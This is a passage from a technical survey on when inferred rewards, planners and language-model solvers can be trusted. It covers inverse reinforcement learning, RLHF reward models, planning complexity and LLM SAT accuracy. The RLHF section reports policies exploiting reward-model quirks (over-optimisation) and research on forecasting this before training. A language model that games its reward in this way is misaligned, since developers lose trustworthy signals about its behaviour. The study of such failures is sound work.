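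Most of this evidence comes from small networks. The exact-radius networks have 50 inputs and two hidden layers of at most 100 units. The attention networks, which use the central operation of language models, handle at most 32 tokens, each represented by at most 16 numbers. The experiments on stopping runs early extend to image classifiers that distinguish 100 or more kinds of object and to a small vision transformer. None of the studies forecasts a verifier's behaviour on a whole language model.

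More computing time alone won't be enough to extend the forecasts to much larger networks, because a model that predicts timeouts has to learn from both runs that finish and runs that don't. If a network is so large that every run times out, the forecast is easy but useless, because the user already knows that the verifier can't handle the network.

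## When can an inferred reward be trusted?

A reward-inference method can return a wrong reward with high confidence if the behaviour it receives fits several rewards equally well, if the person does not choose in the way the method assumes, or if the computation stops before it converges. More computing time can solve only the last of these problems, so the method might be wrong even with unlimited time and no bugs or rounding errors. Under those conditions, a complete neural network verifier would always reach the right verdict.

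### From behaviour to a reward

The environment is usually modelled as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Reinforcement learning looks for the best policy given a reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and gave three algorithms for choosing one.

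Seven years later Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave every candidate reward a probability instead. This requires a model of how people choose. Let Q(s, a) be the total discounted reward a person can expect after taking action a in state s, if they act optimally from then on. The most common model of an imperfect chooser is *Boltzmann rationality*:

P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(αQ(s, b)),

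where the sum covers every action b available in state s. A higher α means more reliable choices. If one of two actions is better by 1, the person takes it 73 per cent of the time when α = 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time when α = 5.

Multiplying these probabilities over all the observed actions gives the *likelihood* of the data under a reward R. Bayes' theorem then gives the *posterior*, the probability of each reward in the light of the data:

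P(R | data) = P(R) × P(data | R) / P(data).

P(data) is difficult to compute because it averages the likelihood over every possible reward. With 16 states and only ten possible reward values for each, there are 10¹⁶ rewards, and the method would have to solve a planning problem for every one. Exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard in general, and *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) points out that approximating it is NP-hard too. These are worst-case results, and some instances are easy. If the person's goal must come from a short list, the computing time grows only in proportion to the length of the list. But the list can be long. In an example from *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), an observer guesses which word someone is spelling with lettered blocks, and 9 to 11 blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words.

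Ramachandran and Amir use sampling to avoid computing P(data). Their program, PolicyWalk, starts from a random reward and repeatedly tries a small change. It accepts any change that raises the posterior. If a change multiplies the posterior by a fraction q, the program accepts it with probability q. This rule uses only the ratio of two posterior values, so P(data) cancels. After enough steps, the program visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability, and the average of the visited rewards is the estimate. If the posterior is right, the best policy for the average reward has the lowest expected loss.

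### When the data fit several rewards

Suppose that a person can be at home, on a ferry or on an island. At each step they can stay where they are or move to a neighbouring place, with the ferry between home and the island. They receive the reward of the place where they end up, and γ is 0.9. Here are two rewards they might have:

| | Home | Ferry | Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes the ferry | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
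| Enjoys the ferry | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Moving from the ferry to the island and staying there is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. The trip from home is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.5 to someone who dislikes the ferry and 9.5 to someone who enjoys it. The best policy for both is to go to the island and stay, so if the person always acts optimally, no amount of observation will distinguish the two rewards.

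Now suppose the island closes. Someone who dislikes the ferry should stay at home, for a total of 0, and someone who enjoys it should ride it forever, for a total of 5. An assistant that inferred the wrong reward might keep someone who dislikes the ferry on it forever, for a total of −5.

A person who makes mistakes reveals more. Under Boltzmann rationality with α = 1, someone on the island leaves it 18 per cent of the time if they dislike the ferry and 38 per cent of the time if they enjoy it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what unlimited data of various kinds would leave undetermined. Knowing which actions are optimal in every state reveals little else about the reward. A full Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward except for two kinds of change:

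- *Potential shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns any number to each state. Along a path these terms cancel, so the total changes only by −Φ of the starting state, whatever the person does.
- *Redistribution* changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. If a trip is equally likely to end in sun or rain, rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of x and 2 − x.

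Redistribution becomes a problem when the environment changes. If the probability of sun rises to 0.6, the average reward for the trip is 1 in the first case and 0.8 + 0.2x in the second, which can be any number. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, the data may put no constraint on the expected reward. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action and the state.

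Ambiguity does less harm if the environment stays the same, because most kinds of data then determine at least one optimal policy. To learn a reward that works elsewhere, one can collect data from several environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed, for a noisy model of choice, that demonstrations under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments can resolve much of the ambiguity. In the example, closing the island for a day and watching what the person does would resolve the ambiguity.

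Another option is to ask people which of two courses of action they prefer. Noisy answers can be more informative than perfect ones. A person who always picks the better option reveals only which one is better. If they instead pick it 73 per cent of the time and α = 1, we can infer that the options differ in value by 1. This inference depends heavily on having the right model of the noise.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who doesn't know how rational a person is. They call the process that turns the person's reward into a policy a *planner*. If the planner can be anything, any reward fits any behaviour. The person who travels to the island may like it and plan well, or may hate it and reliably choose the worst available option.

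Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out such explanations. Some absurd explanations are about as short as a description of the behaviour itself. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that ignores the reward and does whatever the person did. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of similar length, in which the reward is negated and the planner minimises it. Whatever policy an assistant adopts, some reward consistent with the behaviour makes the policy's loss at least half the largest possible loss. Part of the argument is informal, because the length of a description depends on the programming language. They conclude that reward inference needs assumptions about how people's choices relate to what they want, as well as observations.

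### When the model of choice is wrong

Suppose the person dislikes the ferry but leaves the island 38 per cent of the time for some reason outside the model, such as fetching their post. A Bayesian method that assumes α = 1 predicts exactly this behaviour from someone who enjoys the ferry. If the person leaves on 38 of 100 occasions and both rewards were equally probable beforehand, the posterior odds are about 46,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong reward. Collecting more data would increase those odds further.

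Studying such errors in general requires a measure of how wrong a reward is. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) used a distance between rewards that is 0 when they rank policies identically and can reach 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. It then examined which mistakes in the model of choice keep the distance between the inferred reward and the person's true reward small, whatever the true reward is.

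A wrong value of α is harmless, because the method still infers a multiple of the true reward. But if the discount factor or the environment's transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, it is impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5.

Potential shaping explains why the discount factor matters so much. Suppose a solver assumes γ = 0.90 but the person's discount factor is 0.91. The solver can add K(0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s)) to the reward it infers, for any number K, without changing the behaviour it predicts. At the person's own discount factor, this addition equals a harmless shaping term minus 0.01KΦ(s′). If K is 1,000 and Φ is 1 on the ferry and 0 elsewhere, the inferred reward includes a penalty of 10, absent from the person's actual reward, for every step that ends on the ferry.

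A solver that penalizes large rewards would tend not to add such a term. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every reward, but it doesn't show that a typical error is large. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might restore some guarantees, as long as the true reward is still among them.

They also proved that no continuous model of choice is robust to arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy. Under Boltzmann rationality, which is continuous, a person whose rewards are a million times smaller than usual behaves almost at random, and so does someone with the opposite rewards. A tiny error in the observed behaviour can then reverse the inferred preferences. This case is less worrying than the discount factor, because a Bayesian method with the right model of choice would show high uncertainty.

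### When the sampler stops too soon

Sampling can produce a wrong answer even if the data and the choice model are good. Ramachandran and Amir describe the posterior as typically having several peaks. A sampler that moves in small steps may stay near one peak for its whole run, because it rarely accepts the series of moves needed to cross the low-probability region between peaks.

The usual check for convergence is to run several samplers, called *chains*, from different starting points and see whether they differ from each other no more than each varies over time. But suppose the posterior has two separated peaks, and each chain independently has a probability of 0.8 of reaching the larger one and staying there. Four chains then have a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴) of agreeing with each other while all missing the smaller peak. With ten chains the chance is still 11 per cent, and it takes 21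 chains to bring it below 1 per cent.

If the chains disagree, the failure is visible, but the user still doesn't know how probable each peak is, because the share of chains that reach a peak depends on where they started. Chains with similar starting points will agree more often than independent chains.

In one special case, Ramachandran and Amir proved that PolicyWalk converges quickly. If all rewards in a range are equally probable beforehand, and that range shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number of states N grows, the number of steps grows only as N². This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the bound includes the factor

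exp(4αNR_max/(1 − γ)),

where R_max is the largest reward allowed. With α = 1, γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1/N, this is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. The proof also allows for only about one observed action per state, and the exponent grows in proportion to the number of actions. Ramachandran and Amir point out that one can always rescale rewards to fit the range. But shrinking the rewards without raising α amounts to assuming that the person chooses more randomly.

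A better check might seem to be the answer, but Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, proved that checking convergence is itself computationally hard. They measure the distance between two distributions by the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. The checking program receives the rule that generates the chain's next step, a starting point, and a time t_max by which the chain is guaranteed to be within ¼ of its target distribution from any start. For some margin δ, it only has to distinguish two cases:

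- The chain is within ¼ − δ of its target after t steps.
- The chain is still more than ¼ + δ away after ct steps, for some c of at least 1.

It can answer anything in cases between these two. Even so, the task is at least as hard as every problem in a class called SZK, as long as

c < (t_max/4t) × ln(2/(1 + 4δ)).

Theorists believe that no fast method solves every problem in SZK, a class that includes telling whether two sampling programs produce similar or very different outputs. If t is 1,000, t_max is a million and δ is ⅛, the formula lets c be as high as 71. The checker would then have to distinguish a chain that is close to its target after 1,000 steps from one that is still far from it after 71,000.

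If the chain has to converge from every starting point, the task is coNP-hard, which is probably harder still. The task is PSPACE-complete without the guarantee about t_max and with t allowed to be exponentially large. These are all worst-case results, so they don't show that PolicyWalk's chains are among the hard ones.

### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models infer rewards on a much larger scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred ones higher scores. The developers then train the language model, which is the policy here, to produce responses with high scores. A penalty with weight β discourages it from moving far from the original policy π₀. In theory, the best policy for a reward r is

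π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β),

where x is the prompt and y is the response.

Under this formula, training can amplify a rare error. Suppose a reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 responses correctly and scores the other one too high by 1. If the responses are equally good and β is 0.1, training makes the overrated response e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to the rest, so it makes up 96 per cent of the output. A test on responses from the original policy would have found the reward model 99.9 per cent accurate.

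Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated this problem, *over-optimisation*, in 2023. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes how they optimised policies against reward models of several sizes and also scored the results with a separate reference model. The gap between the two scores measured how far the policy was exploiting quirks of its reward model. Their main finding, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), was that continued optimisation can eventually lower the reference score. A developer who tracked only the score being optimised would not notice this decline.

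*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model with a simple quirk. It had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats over-optimisation as a form of distribution shift, because the reward model learns from the original policy's responses but has to score those of a policy that keeps changing. Retraining the reward model at intervals, with more weight on examples the current policy is likely to produce, improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

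### Forecasting where a reward model will mislead

Some recent methods try to predict the effect of a reward before anyone trains on it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, did this for changes to an existing reward model. They sample responses from the current policy and score each one with the old and the new reward model. If f is some feature of a response, such as its length, and Δr is the new score minus the old one, their forecast is

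change in average f ≈ κ × average over prompts of Cov(f, Δr),

where κ is a single number that reflects how far training moves the policy. For example, suppose that four responses to a prompt have 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and that the edit raises their scores by 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The covariance is 12.5, and because it is positive, the policy should start to write longer responses.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. They made eight reward models that placed a higher or lower value on headings and bold type, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources, plus a control that left these values unchanged. They trained each of six starting policies with all nine reward models, for a total of 54 runs, and fixed the forecasts in advance. Training with two of the altered reward models led to extremely long responses, so they excluded those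 two under a rule set beforehand.

Each of the remaining six edits could change four features, which gives 24 cases. In 20 of them the forecast had the same direction for every starting policy, and all 20 forecasts were right. The covariance also explained 82 per cent of the change in formatting and length after 200 training steps. An alternative forecast, based on how much the score falls when someone deletes a feature from a response, explained 50 per cent of that change, and only 7 per cent of the change in length alone.

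These forecasts are about what the policy will do, not whether the result is good. To predict harm, Wang and colleagues replaced f with the gap between the original reward model's score and the average score from two stronger reward models. They ranked the edits by how much they predicted each would widen this gap. The table compares the predicted ranking with the observed one, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. RLOO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods.

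| Experiment | Steps 20–30 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (RLOO) | 0.94 | −0.77 |
| Repeat with rewards equally spread out (RLOO) | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| Repeat with GRPO | 0.89 | −0.83 |

The forecast was very accurate at first but later became misleading. A short trial run would have misled developers too, because the ranking observed at step 25 had also reversed by step 200. The covariance describes the policy's incentives at the start, and these change as the policy changes. In a follow-up experiment that lowered the value of formatting, the incentive had doubled by step 400 at one setting of β and changed sign at another.

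The results were better for three real upgrades, in which a different reward model replaced the original. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that every upgrade would narrow the gap early in training, and their predicted order of the upgrades was still right at step 200. They suggest the results were better because none of the upgrades lowered the value of headings. The forecast also relies on the stronger reward models, so it can't reveal an error they share with the one under test.

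*CriticHack* (2026) proposes a simpler check for robots that learn from a reward based on images. The untrained robot attempts the task, and someone labels the attempts in which it handled the wrong object. If those attempts have a higher average reward than the ones they compete with, the check flags the reward as misleading. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts per study, compared with 5,040 for one training run. In seven of the nine studies, the researchers made their prediction before training. The check can only find mistakes that the untrained robot makes. If a mistake occurs once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 60 per cent chance that it won't appear in 512 attempts.

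A third approach predicts the whole trained policy. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, start from policies that developers have already trained on other rewards. If the new reward is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, the formula for the best policy implies that

log π = log π₀ + w₁(log π₁ − log π₀) + w₂(log π₂ − log π₀) + a constant for each prompt,

where π₁ and π₂ are the best policies for r₁ and r₂. Developers could then look for bad behaviour in the predicted policy before paying for any training. But a new reward model may have a flaw that no combination of the old rewards reproduces, and the prediction would then leave it out.

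### Is there a clause-to-variable ratio for reward inference?

The ratio of clauses to variables roughly predicts how hard a random SAT formula is to solve. The closest counterpart for inferred rewards comes from research on how people infer each other's goals. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) discusses five quantities that Blokpoel and others had analysed: the number of observed actions, the number of goals a person pursues at once, the number of options for each action, the number of options for each goal, and the probability of the most likely explanation. Inference is fast if there are few goals with few options each. Three goals with ten options each give 1,000 combinations to check, whereas 20 such goals give 10²⁰. Limiting only the number of observed actions is not known to make inference fast.

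These quantities concern computing time, not whether the inferred goal is right. The number of observations per unknown reward value doesn't reliably predict correctness either, because more observations can't remove ambiguity, and they increase confidence in the answer even when the model of choice is wrong.

Even when the model of how a person chooses is right, the value of an observation depends on how noisy the person's choices are. In the ferry example, suppose the person enjoys the ferry, α is known, and the two rewards start out equally probable. The last column gives roughly how many times the observer must watch the person choose on the island to reach odds of 20 to 1 for the right reward.

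| α | Leaves if they dislike the ferry | Leaves if they enjoy it | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 49% | 2,400 |
| 1 | 18% | 38% | 29 |
| 10 | 0.00003% | 0.7% | 50 |
| 20 | almost never | 0.005% | 3,500 |

Inference is easiest at an intermediate level of noise, because a very erratic person behaves almost the same under either reward and a very reliable one almost never makes the revealing mistake. The change is gradual in this example. A larger problem might have a sharp threshold, but none of the studies described here measured how often a method recovers the right reward as the amount of data, the noise or the environment varies. Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data and leave finite data sets to future work.

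For reward models, the distance between the trained policy and its starting point might play a similar role. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the edits that moved the policy furthest tended to have the largest late increases in the gap between the reward model and the stronger judges. They then tested this in a new experiment with equal increases and cuts in the value of formatting. The policy again moved further after the cuts, but this time the stronger judges' scores did not fall with distance.

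## When can planners and language models be trusted as solvers?

A user can trust a plan if a separate program has run it in an accurate model of the world, and can trust a claim that no plan exists if a checkable certificate supports it. The same applies to language models that solve planning or constraint problems. Without such checks, a user would have to predict when the language model will be wrong, and the measures of hardness that work for conventional solvers predict this poorly.

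### Classical planning

In *classical planning*, the planner knows the initial state completely and each action has only one possible result. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) analysed the standard version, in which a state is a list of facts that are each true or false. An action has *preconditions*, which must hold before the planner can use it, and *effects*, which are the facts it makes true or false. For example, loading a parcel into a van could require both to be at the depot, and would make "parcel in van" true and "parcel at depot" false.

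Bylander proved that planning is still PSPACE-complete if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. Planning needs only a modest amount of memory because a program can search by halving. With n facts there are 2ⁿ states, so a shortest plan has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. To decide whether N steps are enough to get from one state to another, the program tries every state as a midpoint and checks whether N/2 steps are enough for each half. It repeats this until only single steps remain. The program stores only one midpoint for each level of halving, but it can be extremely slow. With 20 facts it could make about 10¹²⁶ calls, although a program that stores all the roughly one million states can finish in minutes.

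Severe restrictions on actions make planning easier. If actions can only make facts true, no plan needs more steps than there are facts, and the problem drops from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete. If every precondition requires a fact to be true and each action changes only one fact, a fast method solves every instance. Both conditions hold in a slightly modified version of the blocks world, a standard test in which a robot stacks blocks. The robot can always unstack everything and then build the goal stacks from the table up.

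Finding the shortest plan can be hard even when finding some plan is trivial. Suppose actions have no preconditions and each makes three facts true. Taking every action reaches the goal if any plan does, but Bylander proved that deciding whether k actions are enough is NP-complete.

### Easy and hard random planning problems

In 1996 Bylander generated random planning problems and found that they switched from mostly unsolvable to mostly solvable as actions were added. Random 3-SAT has a similar switch in the opposite direction, because adding clauses makes a solution less likely. Almost all planning problems away from the switch were easy. A simple check of the actions' effects identified those with no plan, and a hill-climbing method that never backtracked found plans when there were many actions. Neither method solved the problems near the switch.

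Rintanen (2004), in *Phase Transitions in Classical Planning*, studied those harder problems and noticed a weakness in how Bylander had generated them. In Rintanen's experiments, each action has three preconditions and two effects, and the goal is to reverse every fact in the initial state. If there are n facts and c actions per fact, and the effects are random, the chance that no action produces a given goal fact is about e⁻ᶜ. On average, then, no action produces about n × e⁻ᶜ of the goal facts. With three actions per fact, this is about one goal fact in a problem with 20 facts and about 50 in a problem with 1,000. At any fixed ratio of actions to facts, almost all large problems therefore have no plan, simply because they include a goal fact that no action produces.

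Rintanen designed two generators that avoid this. In Model C, each fact has at least one action that makes it true and at least one that makes it false. Model A also gives every fact about the same number of such actions. With 20 facts, difficulty peaked at about 2.5 actions per fact in Model C and 2 in Model A. Every Model A problem had a plan soon after the number of actions per fact passed 6, while about 1 in 100 Model C problems still had none at 9.

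Of the three planners tested on these problems, SP translates a planning problem into SAT formulas, while FF and LPG use heuristic local search. Standard benchmarks were a poor guide to choosing among them here. FF and LPG were state of the art on those benchmarks, but SP outperformed both on the hard random problems and was the only one efficient enough to solve a large share of problems with 40 or 60 facts.

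The running times cover only problems that have a plan, because none of the three planners can show in general that a problem has no plan. To find problems with plans, Rintanen used a fourth program that explores every reachable state. This program took up to about two minutes on problems with 20 facts and was too slow for larger ones. At low ratios, plans were so rare that Rintanen had to test up to 50,000 problems to find a few hundred with a plan. The average times also leave out runs that exceeded ten minutes, so they understate how hard the hardest problems were.

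Researchers have also built models that predict how long planners will run, in the same way as for SAT solvers. Early models were less accurate, partly because they had few useful features. In 2014 Fawcett and others improved the predictions with a much larger set of features, some of which come from translating the planning problem into SAT.

### What validators and certificates catch

A planner can fail silently by wrongly reporting that no plan exists, by wrongly reporting that its plan is the best possible, or by returning a plan that works only in its model of the world. A *plan validator*, which executes a plan step by step, catches any plan that breaks the model's rules but misses all three failures.

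| Silent failure | Does a plan validator catch it? | Does an unsolvability certificate catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| False claim that no plan exists | No, there is no plan to run | Yes |
| False claim that a plan is optimal | No, it only confirms that the plan works | Yes, if the planner has to certify that no cheaper plan exists |
| Valid plan for a wrong model | No, if the validator uses the same model | No |

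The unsolvability certificates of Eriksson, Röger and Helmert describe a set of states that contains the starting state, contains no goal, and can't be left by any action. Bylander's trivially unsolvable problems have very short certificates. Suppose the goal requires an open door, the door starts closed, and no action opens it. The certificate is the set of all states in which the door is closed. With 20 facts this set has 524,288 members, but instead of listing them, a checker only has to go through the actions and confirm that none opens the door.

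Some of Rintanen's problems need a slightly larger argument. In Model C, the only action that achieves fact A may require fact B, and the only action that achieves B requires A. If both start out false, the certificate is the set of states in which both are false.

A plan is optimal if no shorter plan exists. For example, a 112-step plan is optimal exactly if the problem has no plan of 111 steps or fewer. A planner could therefore certify that the plan is optimal by adding a step counter that enforces the 111-step limit and proving the new problem unsolvable. The counter multiplies the number of states, so this certificate may be much longer.

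Even a correct claim that a plan is optimal can mislead a user who counts actions rather than time steps. SP looks for a plan of one time step, then two, and so on, proving that no plan of each length exists before trying the next. But it allows several actions in the same time step, so it would return a plan with ten actions in three steps rather than one with four actions in four steps.

Neither check helps if the planner's model is wrong. If a map omits a bridge's weight limit, the planner may send a heavy lorry across, and a validator that uses the same map will approve the route. If the map omits the bridge itself, the planner may correctly certify that the map contains no route, even though a real one exists.

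### Language models as planners

The best language models can now compete with the best conventional planners. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks based on the most recent International Planning Competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, and the strongest conventional planner solved 234. A validator checked the solutions, so a wrong plan was a visible failure.

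When Corrêa and colleagues replaced the meaningful names in the tasks with meaningless ones, the language models did worse, although Gemini 3.1 Pro remained competitive. Renaming leaves the states, the actions and the shortest plan unchanged, so no measure of hardness based on these could have predicted the drop in performance.

A language model can also write a formal description of a task, usually in a language called PDDL, and let a planner do the search. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested GPT-5.4 with this method on four sets of tasks from the test suite PlanBench. The model solved every task in three sets and more than 90 per cent in the fourth, far more than when it planned directly. The smaller GPT-5-mini improved from 77 to 92 per cent on average. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 per cent with either method.

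This method moves the risk of error from the search to the task description. If the language model mistranslates the task, a validator that uses the same description will still accept the plan, so the user needs a description from another source to check the plan against.

### Does accuracy fall near the satisfiability threshold?

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on random 3-SAT formulas with at most ten variables. In one version, each formula was presented as a puzzle about choosing dishes so that every guest got at least one dish they liked or avoided one they disliked. The models had to give a solution or report that none existed. Accuracy was high on both sides of the threshold but, for every model except DeepSeek R1, fell to about 10 per cent near it. R1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it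 answers, did better near the threshold than the other models did away from it.

A model could produce this dip by guessing, even though the dip resembles the peak in a SAT solver's running time. A formula with ten variables has 1,024 possible assignments. On average, about 71 of them satisfy the formula if it has two clauses per variable, and about three do if it has 4.3. Suppose a model tries 50 random assignments and reports "no solution" if they all fail. It finds a solution 97 per cent of the time when there are 71, but only 14 per cent when there are three. At high ratios of clauses to variables, it is usually right again because most formulas have no solution. Hazra and colleagues' data fit this explanation for every model except R1, since the other models did better on solvable formulas that had more solutions.

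A model's accuracy can also change with the ratio even if the model always gives the same answer. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested a range of models on formulas with 75 variables. Most models answered "satisfiable" to nearly everything, so they were almost always right at a ratio of 3.5 and almost always wrong at 5 and above. Only GPT-5's answers roughly followed the true switch from satisfiable to unsatisfiable, and they changed later and more gradually.

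To remove this effect, Zhang and colleagues built pairs of nearly identical formulas. They took an unsatisfiable formula and made small edits, such as negating one literal or deleting one clause, until it became satisfiable. A model scores a point only if it classifies both formulas in a pair correctly, so a model that always answers "satisfiable" has an accuracy of 50 per cent but a score of zero.

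The number of variables predicted this score well. With five or ten variables, models often classified nearly every pair correctly. At 25 variables, models without special training in reasoning typically scored below 20 per cent, while GPT-5 scored 79 per cent. In a test at 50 variables, GPT-5 scored 35 per cent and only about a fifth of its runs finished, so most of its failures there were visible. It still did well at 50 variables on pairs of 2-SAT formulas, which can be solved by a fast method. A conventional solver would solve any of these formulas in a fraction of a second.

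Neither study tested a model newer than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. GPT-5.2, a later model, showed the opposite bias on a different problem. *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked it to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points had the same colour, or to report that this was impossible. It recognised 99.8 per cent of the impossible cases but only 5.9 per cent of the possible ones. Since about half of the networks had a colouring, its answer of "impossible" was right only about half the time.

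The same researchers trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to recognise when a graph cannot be fitted onto the wiring of a quantum processor. It was right 98.5 per cent of the time, compared with 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.2. But it had trained on 10,000 labelled instances of this problem, and its accuracy may not carry over to instances from a different source.

### Equal density, unequal work

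On random formulas, the clause-to-variable ratio and the amount of search both change near the threshold, so it is hard to tell which affects a language model. In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, Verma (2026) separated the two using Tseitin formulas, the contradictory constraints on graphs described earlier. Some formulas came from random graphs that are very likely to be *expanders*, in which every group of points has many links to the rest. Others came from ladders, which are two rows of points joined by rungs. Both kinds have about 2.67 clauses per variable and at most three literals per clause, but the expander formulas need exponentially long resolution proofs, while the ladder formulas have short ones.

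At about 60 variables, the SAT solver Glucose reached 51 times as many conflicts (dead ends in its search) on expander formulas as on ladder formulas. The expander formulas were also harder for five other solvers, by factors of 32 to 227 at that size.

If formulas that are hard for solvers were also hard for language models, the models would be less accurate on expander formulas. Verma gave 243 formulas to each of three models and asked only for a verdict. The table shows the share of correct verdicts, counting a missing verdict as wrong. The conflict counts are medians for Glucose on formulas with 24 variables, except the pigeonhole formula, which has 30 variables.

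| Formulas | Conflicts | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, satisfiable | 2.5 | 92% | 100% | 38% |
| Random, unsatisfiable | 11 | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Tseitin, ladder | 33 | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Tseitin, expander | 113 | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Pigeonhole (only three) | 157 | 100% | 33% | 100% |

Llama 3.3 did 20 points better on ladder formulas than on expander formulas, and Mistral Large 3 did 17 points better, but Llama 4 did 32 points worse. The average difference was 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. Across all the unsatisfiable formulas, the models were slightly more accurate on those that took Glucose more work to solve. The ratio of clauses to variables did not consistently predict accuracy.

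The comparison is weaker than the 51-fold difference suggests. Verma used formulas with 12 to 30 variables because the models would have failed on almost all larger ones. On formulas with 12 to 24 variables, Glucose ran into only about 3.5 times as many conflicts on expander formulas as on ladder formulas.

The models may also have been guessing. All Tseitin formulas in the test are unsatisfiable, so accuracy on them is the share of "unsatisfiable" verdicts. In five of the six cases, accuracy was below the 50% expected from random guessing. If a model doesn't search, there is no reason to expect it to do worse on formulas that require a longer search, so a model that can solve these formulas might behave differently. None of the three models tested was a frontier model in late 2026.

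Verma then changed only how formulas were written, making 15 new versions of each of five pigeonhole formulas by renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses and literals. These changes do not affect the length of the shortest resolution proof. Llama 3.3 was right about all five originals but about only 7 per cent of the new versions. Llama 4 was wrong about all five originals and right about 7 per cent of the new versions.

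Llama 3.3 may have recognised the textbook layout of the pigeonhole formulas. When Verma gave it satisfiable formulas that resembled them, it labelled 19 per cent of them unsatisfiable, compared with 2 per cent of random formulas with the same size and ratio. Llama 4 showed almost no such effect. A user can test for this weakness by renaming the variables and asking again, because renaming doesn't change the right answer.

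Solver hardness also did not predict how much a model writes before it answers. Nemotron 3 Ultra, a reasoning model, wrote a median of 8,385 tokens (word fragments) on expander formulas and 9,998 on ladder formulas. With larger formulas and a higher token limit, it wrote slightly more on the expander formulas, but that difference could be due to chance. On the random unsatisfiable formulas, which are easy for Glucose, every run that gave a verdict used up the limit of 16,384 tokens, and fewer than 4 per cent of the model's answers were right. A SAT solver's running time would not have predicted that the model would do worst on these formulas.

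Verma cites one study with a different result, in which Jiang and Cai found in 2026 that Tseitin formulas on different graphs varied greatly in difficulty for language models. But the formulas also varied in length and number of variables, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that size alone can have a large effect.

### Solvers written by language models

A language model can avoid long chains of reasoning about each instance by writing a program that solves them all. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, tested this on 100 combinatorial problems, such as scheduling bus drivers and designing delivery routes, with 4,577 instances in total. They tried three methods:

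- *Python*: the model writes the whole search algorithm itself.
- *Solver library*: the model writes a Python program that passes the constraints to CP-SAT, an established solver.
- *MiniZinc*: the model describes the problem in a special modelling language, and CP-SAT solves it.

The table shows the outcome for each instance within a 256-second limit. A wrong answer has the right format but fails the researchers' check, either because it breaks a constraint or because a better solution exists.

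| Model and method | Correct | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Python | 63% | 15% | 22% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, solver library | 70% | 8% | 21% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, MiniZinc | 52% | 4% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Python | 61% | 10% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, solver library | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniZinc | 54% | 4% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Python | 29% | 19% | 52% |
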